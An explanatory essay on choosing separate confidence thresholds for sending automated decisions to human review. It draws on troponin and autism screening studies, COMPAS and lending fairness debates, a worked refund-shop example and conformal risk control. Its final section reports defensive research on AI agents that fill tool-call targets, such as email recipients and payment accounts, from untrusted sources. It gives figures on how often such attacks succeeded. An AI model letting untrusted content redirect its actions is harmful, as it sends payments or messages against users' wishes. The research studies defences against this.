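Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. The usual cut-off is the 99th centile, the level that only one healthy person in 100 exceeds. For one high-sensitivity test, that level is 34 nanograms per litre in men, 16 in women and 26 for both sexes combined. A single cut-off of 26 would miss women with levels between 16 and 26, which are unusually high for a woman, and flag men with levels between 26 and 34, which are normal for a man.

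Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, analysed the effect of separate cut-offs for men and women in High-STEACS, a trial of 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. The patients' doctors suspected a heart attack or a related condition. Each hospital began with an older test and a single cut-off of 40 or 50, then switched to a new test with separate cut-offs. The organisers chose at random which five hospitals would switch early (*High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, the trial's main report). Laboratories ran both tests on every patient but gave doctors only one result, so the researchers could see whom each test would have flagged.

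| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 22,562 | 25,720 |
| Heart damage found by the old test | 3,521 (16%) | 5,068 (20%) |
| Heart damage found by the new test and cut-offs | 4,991 (22%) | 5,369 (21%) |
| Increase | 42% | 6% |
| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year, before the switch | 18% | 18% |
| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year, after the switch | 17% | 15% |

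The last two rows cover only patients who had heart damage under the new cut-offs. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar differences, the women's rate of heart attack or cardiovascular death was 11% higher after the switch, with an interval from 8% lower to 33% higher. The men's rate was 15% lower, with an interval from 29% lower to 1% higher. Both intervals include no change, so neither result shows a clear change.

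This comparison could easily miss a modest benefit, because the old test would have flagged about 70% of these women anyway. The 1,470 women whom only the new test flagged had 195 of the 857 later heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. If being flagged had prevented a fifth of those 195, the total would have fallen by less than 5%, which is well within the interval. Given the trial's result, a large benefit across all the women is still unlikely.

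Lee and colleagues suggest that the most important explanation may be how doctors treated flagged patients. Even after the switch, doctors treated women with heart damage much less often than men. They gave 15% of the women a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, such as a stent or bypass surgery, compared with 34% of the men. They prescribed a new statin to 16% of the women and 26% of the men.

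Some of this gap has a medical reason. Among the 1,270 newly flagged women whose damage experts could classify, about half had damage caused by something other than a poor blood supply to the heart. The usual treatments may not help those patients. But the gap also appeared among patients with a type 1 heart attack, the classic kind that starts with disease in a coronary artery. After the switch, 35% of these women had a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 57% of the men. The newly flagged women also got less treatment than the women the old test would have caught, which suggests doctors took a small rise in troponin less seriously.

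Other explanations are possible. Treatment seemed to work less well in women, but that comparison is unreliable because doctors choose whom to treat. The women were also older (75 on average, against 68 for the men) and more likely to die of something other than heart disease. Still, the gap in treatment is a warning for any system that escalates cases. If the shop lowers a threshold on a fraud score and its staff approve the extra flagged refunds without checking them, the new threshold will catch no more fraud.

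The trial changed the test and the cut-off at the same time, so some of the newly flagged women would have been found without separate cut-offs. The new test with a cut-off of 26 for everyone would still have flagged at least 569 of the 1,470, so the lower cut-off for women accounts for at most 901. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare separate cut-offs directly with a uniform one. They point to another trial, CODE-MI, for that comparison. Its design paper, *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin—Optimizing the Diagnosis*, describes a test in 30 hospitals of whether a lower cut-off for women improves their diagnosis, treatment and outcomes. A Danish trial focuses on patients whose results fall between the old and new cut-offs, since the change affects only them.

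High-STEACS offers some evidence that a result of 16 in women indicates roughly the same risk as 34 in men. Among patients whom only the new test flagged, 13% of the women and 14% of the men had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year. Most of these patients were fairly close to the threshold, so their outcomes are a better guide to the risk there than the overall average. But only 301 of them were men, so the data are compatible with a much higher or lower risk in women than in men.

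*Sex-Specific Cut-Offs for High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin* describes a study of 2,734 patients in which separate cut-offs changed the diagnosis of only two women and one man. The study used a test for troponin T, a protein related to the troponin I measured in the Scottish trial. Lee and colleagues expected separate cut-offs to have a smaller effect with tests whose results differ less between healthy men and women, and in hospitals that already used a lower cut-off.

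The new international definition of a heart attack nevertheless supports separate cut-offs because a single limit can contribute to missed diagnoses in women, according to Exame's *Nova diretriz global muda forma de diagnosticar infarto* (2026). Adevărul's *Se schimbă definiția infarctului* reports that Nicholas Mills, who led the work on the definition and was one of the High-STEACS researchers, said the criteria had been unintentionally biased against women. High-STEACS supports the case that separate cut-offs improve diagnosis, but it doesn't show that they help women live longer.

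### Autism screening and missing diagnoses

Amit, Bilu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data*, used records from Israeli clinics where nurses check whether young children reach milestones in speech, movement and social behaviour. They trained a model to predict autism from these milestones, the child's sex, and the mother's age and education. They then tested it on the records of 57,190 other children at age two.

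A single cut-off left 95% of all the children without an autism diagnosis unflagged (95% specificity) and flagged 45.1% of those with a diagnosis. The results differed between groups. The researchers also tried a separate cut-off for each group, chosen to give 95% specificity within that group.

| Group | Recorded autism | Found with one cut-off | Specificity with one cut-off | Found with the group's own cut-off |
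|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 1.3% | 29.6% | 98.4% | 47.7% |
| Boys | 4.1% | 49.7% | 91.6% | 42.5% |
| Arab children | 1.2% | 36.0% | 97.2% | 43.2% |
| Jewish children | 3.4% | 47.9% | 94.3% | 46.0% |

Amit and colleagues conclude that group-specific cut-offs are preferable because a single cut-off misses more children in groups with a lower base rate. The percentages for girls look clearly better with separate cut-offs, but converting them into approximate numbers of children shows the drawback.

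| | Girls | Boys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with recorded autism | 362 | 1,203 | 1,565 |
| Found with one cut-off | 107 | 598 | 705 |
| Found with separate cut-offs | 173 | 511 | 684 |
| False alarms with one cut-off | 440 | 2,365 | 2,805 |
| False alarms with separate cut-offs | 1,374 | 1,407 | 2,781 |

Separate cut-offs would find 66 more girls and 87 fewer boys with recorded autism, with almost the same number of false alarms overall. With one cut-off, about one in five flagged children of either sex had recorded autism. With separate cut-offs, the share falls to 11% for girls and rises to 27% for boys. If the records are right, the clinics would be sending girls for assessment on weaker evidence than boys.

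The records may miss some autistic children, though, because the study counted a child as autistic only if the family received a state disability allowance for autism. An autistic child whose parents never sought a diagnosis, or never claimed the allowance, was counted as not autistic. In the full set of 1.2 million children, the recorded rate was 1.7% for Jewish children, 0.7% for Muslim Arab children and 0.2% for Muslim Bedouin children. Amit and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gaps reflect real differences in autism or differences in awareness, stigma and access to services.

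With the single cut-off, about 14% of flagged Arab children had a recorded autism diagnosis, compared with 23% of flagged Jewish children. If autism is rarer among Arab children, the model is overestimating their risk, and a lower cut-off would send more of them for unnecessary assessments. If doctors are failing to diagnose Arab children, some of the apparent false alarms are children with autism, and a lower cut-off would find more of these undiagnosed children.

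Missing diagnoses would also make the figure of 43.2% misleading. If the true rate among the 18,563 Arab children in the test were 3.4%, the same as the recorded rate among Jewish children, 631 of them would have autism, instead of the 223 on record. With its separate cut-off, the model found about 96 of the 223. If it flagged the other 408 at the same 5% rate as children without autism, it would find about 20 of them. That would bring the total to about 116 of the 631 Arab children with autism, or 18%.

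The model also did worst in the group where it could be most useful, the 47,190 children for whom nobody had raised a concern or made a referral for further checks by the age of two. It found only 18.7% of the autistic children in this group with the single cut-off, and 28.4% with a separate one.

Nobody used the model's scores to refer children in this study, so it can't show whether either kind of cut-off would have led to earlier help. Before a clinic adopts separate cut-offs, specialists could assess a random sample of children from each group, including children without a diagnosis, to find out how much autism the records miss.

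## When are separate thresholds justified?

Separate thresholds are justified when a mistake does more harm, relative to the effort of a review, in one segment than in another. Other differences between segments are usually better handled in other ways, such as correcting the score or having people review every case in the segment. When the segments are groups of people, such as men and women, researchers disagree about whether the thresholds should differ, and some laws forbid different thresholds.

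### A decision procedure

The shop can ask four questions about each segment, in this order.

| Question | If yes | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Does a mistake cost more or less here, relative to a review? | Set a separate threshold from the costs | Yes, for medium and high risk |
| Do the scores overstate or understate accuracy here? | Correct the scores, not the threshold | Probably, for high risk |
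| Are high-scoring cases wrong about as often as low-scoring ones? | Send every case to a person, or change the model | Not yet known |
| Are there too few cases to judge? | Pool them with a segment at least as risky, or send them to a person | Yes, for medium risk |

The shop can answer the question about costs without test data. The cost rule gives thresholds of 0.90, 0.98 and 0.999 based on what a review and a mistake each cost, so the shop could have calculated them before running the system. A test can still show that the scores are too poor for those thresholds to work.

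If mistakes cost the same in both segments and only the scores are inaccurate, the shop should correct the scores. Suppose a mistake costs £50 on both clothes and laptops. Clothes refunds scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time, but laptop refunds with the same score are right only 90% of the time. The shop could raise the laptop cut-off to 0.95, or it could convert a laptop score of 0.95 to 0.90 and keep one cut-off of 0.90. The same laptop refunds go to staff either way. But if reviews later become cheaper and the right threshold rises to 0.92, a shop with corrected scores changes one number, while a shop with two cut-offs also has to recalculate the laptop cut-off.

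*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives a real example from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, women who scored seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five, and the two-point difference held across the whole scale. A court that used one cut-off on the raw score would therefore detain some women who were less risky than men it released. Wisconsin avoids this by using tools that estimate risk separately for each sex, so one cut-off represents the same estimated risk for everybody.

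Sometimes nobody can correct the score. A D-dimer level is a raw blood measurement, so the lung-clot study adjusted the cut-offs instead.

No threshold helps if the score doesn't separate mistakes from correct decisions. Suppose the higher-scoring half of the shop's 210 automated high-risk refunds contains 10 mistakes and the lower-scoring half contains 11. Raising the cut-off to the midpoint would halve coverage and leave the error rate at about 10%. Mistakes would still cost an average of £500 per automated refund, against £5 for a review, so staff should decide all high-risk refunds until the shop has a better model.

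Suppose the higher-scoring half had one mistake and the lower-scoring half had 20. The score would rank the refunds well, but automating a refund in the higher-scoring half would still cost about £48 in expected mistakes, so reviewing everything would remain cheaper if reviewers were always right. If reviewers were wrong 2% of the time, a review would cost £105 including their mistakes, and automating the higher-scoring half would look cheaper. One mistake in 105 refunds is weak evidence for that, because the true mistake rate could be as high as 5%.

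O'Neill and Costello describe an extreme version of the problem, in which a hundred people have identical recorded details and exactly 50 of them have the outcome in question. The group is large enough to show that the true rate is near one half, so either prediction would be wrong about half the time. Data on more people with the same details wouldn't help. Their classifier makes no prediction in such cases, and they suggest passing them to an expert or recording more facts about each person. However, their test doesn't account for costs. It can also reject a prediction that is right for nearly everyone in a large group, because the sample is big enough to show that there are exceptions. A shop that followed the test literally would send staff many £15 refunds that the system handles well.

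Small segments need a cautious default. If the shop starts selling bicycles and its first 40 automated bicycle refunds are all decided correctly, the true error rate could still be almost 9%. If mistakes on bicycles cost about as much as those on medium-risk refunds and are unlikely to be more frequent, the shop can treat bicycles as medium risk for now. It will waste some £5 reviews if bicycles turn out to be safer, but treating them as low risk would lead to extra mistakes at £250 each if they turned out to be riskier.

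O'Neill and Costello also use larger groups to help judge small ones. When three of six people have an outcome, both predictions fit the data equally well, so their classifier chooses the one that best fits the broader groups those six belong to. They don't require the broader group to be at least as risky as the small one, but the shop should, because its broadest group is "all refunds", most of which are small and easy.

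The medium-risk segment's result was "not enough data", and the only riskier segment available for pooling has failed. If the shop keeps to its 2% limit, staff must decide medium-risk refunds until more data arrive or a stricter threshold passes a new test.

### What the shop would save

With a single threshold of 0.90, the 127 wrong decisions cost £117,100 and the 1,230 reviews cost £6,150, for a total of £123,250 per 10,000 requests. Sending every high-risk refund to staff adds 210 reviews and prevents 21 wrong decisions.

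| What staff review | Reviews | Total cost if reviewers make no errors | Total cost if they get 2% of the newly reviewed cases wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds scored below 0.90 | 1,230 | £123,250 | £123,250 |
| Those, and all high-risk refunds | 1,440 | £19,300 | £40,300 |
| Those, and all high- and medium-risk refunds | 2,800 | £17,600 | £45,400 |
| Everything | 10,000 | £50,000 | £85,000 |

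At the single threshold, the system costs the shop more than having no automation, because it saves nearly £44,000 in reviews but loses £117,100 through mistakes.

Reviewer error makes a large difference. If staff get 2% of the 210 extra refunds wrong, that is about four mistakes at £5,000 each, or £21,000, which more than doubles the total from £19,300 to £40,300. Reviewing the high-risk refunds still saves £82,950, and it would pay until staff got about 9.9% of them wrong. (Staff presumably make mistakes on the 1,230 refunds they already review, too. At 2%, those would add £11,500 to every row and leave the comparison unchanged.)

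The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact error rate either. At 6.6%, the bottom of the 95% interval, about 14 of the 210 refunds would be mistakes, and reviewing the refunds would still save about £47,000 after allowing for reviewer error.

The decision is much closer for medium-risk refunds. Reviewing all 1,360 that the system now decides alone would save £1,700 if staff were perfect and lose £5,100 if they were wrong 2% of the time. So a shop that keeps to its error limit may have to pay for reviews that the cost rule wouldn't recommend. It could reasonably accept a £5,100 loss to stay within the limit, but it should do so knowingly. A cut-off of about 0.96 or 0.98, which would send staff only the more doubtful medium-risk refunds, may produce a better result than either figure.

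### When there are too few reviewers

So far the shop could buy as many reviews as it wanted at £5 each. If it has a fixed number of staff, it should spend their time where they prevent the most harm. The expected loss that a review avoids is

avoidable loss = (1 − p − e) × cost of a mistake

where p is the chance that the system is right and e is the chance that the reviewer is wrong. The shop sorts its refunds by this figure and reviews from the top until the staff run out of time.

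A system might score its decision on a £15 refund at 0.60 and its decision on a £4,000 refund at 0.99, where a wrong decision would lose £50 on the first and £5,000 on the second. If reviewers make no mistakes, reviewing the small refund avoids an expected loss of 0.40 × £50, or £20, while reviewing the large one avoids 0.01 × £5,000, or £50. Reviewers should therefore check the large refund first, even though the system is far more confident about it.

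Stopping at a certain point on the list sets a single cut-off on avoidable loss. If the cut-off is L, the shop reviews a refund when p < 1 − (L ÷ cost of a mistake), which gives a different confidence threshold in each segment.

| Smallest avoidable loss worth a review | Low-risk threshold | Medium-risk threshold | High-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| £20 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.996 |
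| £50 | No reviews | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The top row shows the ordinary cost rule, which applies when the shop has enough staff. As staff become scarcer, L rises and the low-risk threshold falls fastest. When L reaches £50, the shop reviews no low-risk refunds, however low the system's confidence is, because a mistake on one can't cost more than £50.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves a closely related result about pretrial detention. If a court can detain only a fixed number of defendants, it prevents as much violent crime as possible by detaining everyone above a single level of risk. Otherwise it would be detaining someone less dangerous than a person it had released, and swapping the two would prevent more crime without detaining more people. The paper treats every violent crime as equally harmful, so it ranks defendants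 by risk alone. When harms differ, as they do for refunds, the same argument applies to risk multiplied by harm.

The shop can get most of its savings without hiring anyone. Suppose staff can do only the 1,230 reviews they do now. To review the other 210 high-risk refunds, they would have to stop reviewing 210 low-risk ones, most obviously those scored just below 0.90. If the system gets 12% of these wrong, it makes 25 more mistakes, which cost £1,250. Total cost still falls from £123,250 to £19,500, again assuming that reviewers make no errors.

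The ranking works only if the scores are calibrated. The shop's high-risk scores probably aren't, so it should use the 10% error rate it measured until it corrects them. If reviews take different amounts of time, the shop should rank them by avoidable loss per minute. A one-hour review that avoids £50 should wait behind six ten-minute reviews that avoid £20 each. Every needless review also delays someone else's. Wynants and colleagues make this point about hospitals with long waiting lists, where a false alarm should count more heavily because it holds up patients who need treatment.

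L is also useful for budgeting. If L settles at £50 while a review costs £5, the shop is skipping reviews worth ten times what they cost and should hire more reviewers.

### One cut-off or equal error rates?

Suppose the shop compares customers who write in English with those who write in other languages. A wrong decision costs the same for both groups and the scores are calibrated for both, so the procedure gives one threshold. The system may still escalate honest customers in one group much more often than in the other. There is a long dispute, mostly over bail and loans, about whether such a difference is unfair and whether separate thresholds would be a good remedy.

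Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue for a single cut-off on calibrated risk. Detaining a defendant is worthwhile when the chance of violent reoffending exceeds some value c, which is the burden of detention measured in crimes prevented. That comparison doesn't depend on race, so a single cut-off gives the best result and holds everyone to the same standard. They prove that if a court also requires equal detention rates or equal false positive rates across races, the best rule still uses thresholds, but these almost always differ by race.

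To measure the downsides of this, they trained a risk model on 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County and set each rule to detain 30% of them.

| What the rule equalises between races | Detainees whom one cut-off would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of defendants detained | 17% | 9% |
| Share detained among those who would not reoffend violently | 14% | 7% |
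| Share detained among those with a similar number of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

A single cut-off also has a drawback. In one study, it detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that everyone who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. This usually requires a different cut-off for each group. They also describe a stricter rule, equalised odds, under which people who would default must also have the same chance of getting a loan across groups. One cut-off per group often can't achieve this, so the lender may have to set two for a group and decide at random for applicants who fall between them. That means treating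 identical applicants differently, which O'Neill and Costello consider a violation of the most basic kind of equal treatment.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tests several threshold rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Its example lender makes money on any borrower with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|
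| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal chances for people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equal chances for people who would repay, and for those who would default | 80.2% |
| Equal share of loans in each group | 69.8% |

With one cut-off, black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have. The scores were also less accurate for minority groups, which made reliable borrowers in those groups harder to identify. Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender should pay for this inaccuracy because the lender, unlike the borrower, can collect better data. With one cut-off, the lender may have little reason to score a small group accurately, but inaccurate scores for that group cost it money if it must approve reliable borrowers at the same rate in every group.

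I find this incentive argument the strongest one for separate cut-offs, but it depends on what happens to the extra people who get through.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that borrowers who default pay fees and damage their own credit. A looser cut-off for a badly scored group can therefore hurt some of the people it is meant to help.

Equalised odds also requires the lender to treat every group as if its scores were as inaccurate as the worst group's. Hardt and colleagues found that this made it slightly harder for reliable borrowers in all groups to get loans. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises this kind of equality as "levelling down".

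### Why both sides can't have everything

A tool can rarely meet both standards at once. When journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, they found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both claims can be true, because four quantities constrain one another:

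false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Precision is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 30% for both groups, its false positive rate must be 49% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants. No choice of cut-offs can change those rates without changing the precision or the miss rate. The same constraint applied to the shop's fraud alarm. Its error rates were equal for small and large requests, so the share of its alarms that were correct had to differ between them.

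*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves. The three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to human judges too.

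Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that hardly anyone needs exact equality. Depending on the use, a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, and they found models within such margins on five real datasets. By Chouldechova's formula, if precision and the miss rate are each allowed to be five points higher for black defendants, the gap in false positive rates in the example shrinks from 19 points to about seven. With a better tool, whose precision is 80% for white defendants, the same allowance shrinks the gap from seven points to less than one. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that near-equality requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but it can be possible in more cases than the name "impossibility theorem" suggests.

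*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues instead that the impossibility results show a conflict between flawed definitions, not a deeper limit on fairness. It still allows exceptions to the single cut-off. Detaining people from one group might do more social harm than detaining people from another, or lending more to a poor community might improve the distribution of wealth over time. These exceptions depend on differences in the harm or benefit of a decision, so they fall under the first question in the shop's procedure.

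A single cut-off on calibrated scores can also hide discrimination. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of black and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk score of at least 30%. The scores assign black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but assign every white defendant 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet the court detains only black defendants. A tester would catch this by checking both calibration and whether the score ranks cases within each group.

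To weigh the two goals, operators can plot how fair each rule is against how well it serves the decision maker's goal. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Choosing among those rules is a value judgement.

The two sides agree more about what to do first. Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend collecting more data to reduce errors, and Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting cut-offs only when better data and features are not an option. For the shop, that means improving the scores for customers who write in other languages before considering a separate threshold for them. The shop can also make errors less harmful, for example by having staff answer escalated customers the same day.

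### Legal limits

The refund segments raise few legal problems because they are based on how much harm a mistake would do, whereas segments based on race or sex raise more.

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs for them, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't keep one cut-off and recalibrate the scores separately for men and women, even if the procedure above would recommend it.

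A single cut-off isn't automatically lawful either. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone, but it excluded many black employees and had little to do with job performance.

American governments also face constitutional limits on separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect race-specific cut-offs for detention to trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply under the Equal Protection Clause. Courts have been more open to the use of sex in risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a sex-specific risk tool in sentencing because it made the estimates more accurate, although the court did not rule on equal protection.

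The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit, to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It doesn't set a confidence threshold or require a person to decide every case. The oversight duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An ordinary refund system probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

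### What separate thresholds cost

Each extra threshold needs its own evidence. If the shop required 149 error-free automated cases for each of the 48 combinations of harm, sensitivity, difficulty and customer group, it would need at least 7,152 cases, and it would have to collect new cases whenever it changed the model.

Small differences in the cost of a mistake don't justify separate thresholds. Suppose a mistake costs £50 on clothes and £60 on shoes, which gives thresholds of 0.90 and about 0.917. If 400 of every 10,000 requests are shoe refunds that score between the two, reviewing each one costs £5 and avoids an average loss of about £5.50. The separate threshold would save £200 per 10,000 requests, before the cost of maintaining it.

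Thresholds estimated from data, like the subgroup cut-offs in the coronary study, are also less stable than thresholds calculated from costs. The shop's 0.98 threshold for medium-risk refunds changes only when the cost of a review or a mistake changes, although the scores still need testing.

Separate thresholds create arbitrary jumps at segment boundaries. If high risk begins at £1,000, the system may pay a £999 refund scored 0.985 without review but send a £1,001 refund scored 0.998 to staff. Wynants and colleagues object to risk groups in medicine for a similar reason, since patients with almost the same risk can be put in different groups. The shop can avoid the jump by estimating the cost of a mistake for each refund and calculating the threshold from that. It would still need segments for testing.

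People also have reasons to move cases across a boundary. A customer who wants a quick answer can split a £4,000 claim into five claims of £800. A manager with a long queue can relabel high-risk refunds as medium risk. At the error rate in the shop's test, each high-risk refund that goes unreviewed as a result saves £5 and costs £500 on average. The shop can make this harder by taking the amount from the order record and adding up claims from the same order. It should also watch for a sudden cluster of refunds just under £1,000, which would suggest that someone has learned the threshold.

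## How are separate thresholds set, and how are they kept valid?

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated. If they aren't, the shop can use conformal risk control to choose each segment's threshold directly from labelled cases. This method limits how often the system makes mistakes in the segment, as long as future cases resemble the labelled ones. A new model, a new prompt or a different kind of customer can break that condition, so the shop has to keep checking its thresholds and sometimes reset them.

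### Dilution

Suppose a segment makes up a share p of all cases, and the shop checks only that the overall error rate is at most a. All the permitted mistakes could fall in that one segment, so its error rate could be as high as

a ÷ p

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that send emails and make payments. About 12% of the details the agents filled in were targets, such as an email's recipient or the account for a payment. If every error fell on a target, an overall limit of 1% would permit an error rate of about 8% for targets. The paper proves that the overall rate alone cannot guarantee a tighter limit.

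Dilution is much worse for the shop, because high-risk refunds make up only 2.4% of its automated decisions. An overall limit of 2% permits 175 mistakes in 8,770 decisions. If all 175 were among the 210 high-risk refunds, the error rate there would be 83%. To guarantee a high-risk error rate under 2% using the overall figure alone, the shop could allow only four mistakes in all 8,770 decisions. The low-risk segment alone had 72 mistakes, an acceptable rate of 1%, so the system would have to escalate thousands of harmless refunds to meet that limit.

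In one test by Rahman and colleagues, the overall error rate was only 2.9%, below the overall limit of 10%, but the system let through every target that had been tampered with.

### Choosing a cut-off for one segment

Conformal risk control takes n labelled cases from a segment and an error limit a. The shop needs to know whether the system's proposed answer was right in every case, including the ones it would escalate. It then follows these steps:

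1. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Lower the cut-off gradually, counting the mistakes k at or above it.
3. Keep the lowest cut-off for which (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ a.
4. If no cut-off qualifies, send every case in the segment to a person.

Suppose the shop now has 199 labelled bicycle refunds and keeps its limit of 2%. The highest scores among the system's mistakes are 0.991, 0.978, 0.965, 0.957 and 0.941.

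| Cut-off | Mistakes at or above it | (k + 1) ÷ 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.992 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.979 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.966 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 0.958 | 3 | 2.0% |
| 0.942 | 4 | 2.5% |

The shop chooses 0.958. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next refund, whose right answer nobody knows yet. If the old and new refunds are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to hold any place among the 200. Even if we count it as a confident mistake, at most four of the 200 are mistakes above the cut-off, so the chance that the next refund is one of them is at most 4 in 200. This argument doesn't require calibrated scores, and poor scores only force the cut-off higher.

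The method limits the generalised risk, which is wrong automated decisions as a share of all cases in the segment, including escalated ones. The automated error rate is the share of automated decisions that are wrong, and it can exceed the shop's limit. If 120 of the 199 bicycle refunds score at least 0.958, the system gets three of them wrong, so its automated error rate is 2.5%, which is over the limit. The method uses generalised risk because it can only rise as the cut-off falls, whereas the automated error rate can rise or fall.

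To limit the automated error rate itself, the shop can use a rule from *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (Baghi, 2026). The shop chooses a cut-off using half of the segment's cases, then tests that one cut-off on the other half with an exact bound. Half of 199 refunds would be too few, because confirming a 2% limit takes at least 149 automated decisions without a mistake.

### The smallest limit a segment can support

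Even with no mistakes, the formula gives 1 ÷ (n + 1), which is the smallest limit that n cases can support. A 2% limit needs at least 49 cases, a 1% limit needs 99 and a 0.1% limit needs 999.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that a better formula can't get around this. Suppose a shop has labelled 30 refunds, all correct, and wants a 2% limit on automated mistakes. If exactly one of 31 refunds is a confident mistake, there is a 1 in 31 chance, or 3.2%, that it is the next refund and not one of the 30 already labelled. The shop would then see 30 correct refunds and automate the wrong one. Any fixed rule that automates after 30 correct refunds can therefore exceed the limit. The shop can avoid this only by using other information, for example by pooling bicycle refunds with those for similar products.

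Small segments also leave part of their limit unused. With a 2% limit, the formula allows no mistakes in 98 cases and one in 99, so a segment with 98 cases has an effective limit of about 1%.

The same method can limit cost instead of errors. The extra 1 becomes the highest possible cost of a mistake. If that is £5,000 and the shop will accept an average loss of £5 per refund, it needs at least 999 cases. Aldirawi and Guo point out that this must be a true maximum. The most expensive mistake in the sample isn't enough, because the next one could cost more.

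### An average or a confidence level?

The 2% in the bicycle example is an average over all the samples of 199 refunds that the shop might have drawn. The cut-off will be too low for some samples and too high for others. If no scores are tied, the true rate will be above 2% for about 44% of samples.

The shop may prefer a cut-off with at most a 5% chance of letting mistakes exceed the limit. With 199 bicycle refunds, this means allowing no mistakes above the cut-off, so the cut-off rises from 0.958 to 0.992. If 40 refunds score that high, coverage falls from 60% to 20%. The smallest usable sample for a 2% limit rises from 49 to 149.

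Staying within the limit on average may be good enough for a company with hundreds of similar thresholds, because the errors above and below the limit tend to balance out. A shop with one threshold for its £4,000 refunds depends on a single sample, so it should use the stricter version despite its drawbacks.

If the shop tests 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, that threshold may have passed by luck. Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026), in *SCOUT*, avoid this by testing thresholds in a fixed order. Their software outlines tissue on microscope slides and flags doubtful slides for review. They start with a threshold that flags every slide, loosen it one step at a time and stop at the first failed test.

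The target was for at most 10% of cases to contain a bad outline that the software hadn't flagged, with 95% confidence. In the final test, this happened in 11 of 113 cases, or 9.7%, and the software flagged 31% of the slides. Lowering the limit to 5% reduced such cases to three but required people to review 71% of the slides.

This guarantee also has a dilution problem, because it covers all sources of slides together. One source supplied 30 of the 113 cases but 10 of the 21 with a bad outline, flagged or not. Tommasino and Rinaldi acknowledge that the limit doesn't apply separately to that source.

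### Separate limits for the parts of an agent's action

Rahman and colleagues applied conformal risk control to the details that an AI agent fills in when it uses a tool. They sorted these details into roles, such as targets, commands, credentials (passwords and access keys) and ordinary content. They then scored each detail by how strongly it seemed to come from an untrusted source, and set a separate threshold for each role. The thresholds are separate because an email's text may reasonably draw on a web page the agent has read, but the choice of recipient shouldn't. If a score is above the threshold, the software restores a trusted value when it has one, and stops or escalates when it doesn't.

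They tested this on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a limit of 1% for targets. Separate thresholds gave error rates between 0.0% and 0.3%. They also tried four ways of setting a single threshold. Each exceeded the limit on at least one model, and the highest error rate was 21.2%.

However, separate thresholds stopped a lot of useful work. The next table shows averages across the six models, using a score that a real system could calculate.

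| | No protection | One overall limit of 10% | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that changed a high-risk detail | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
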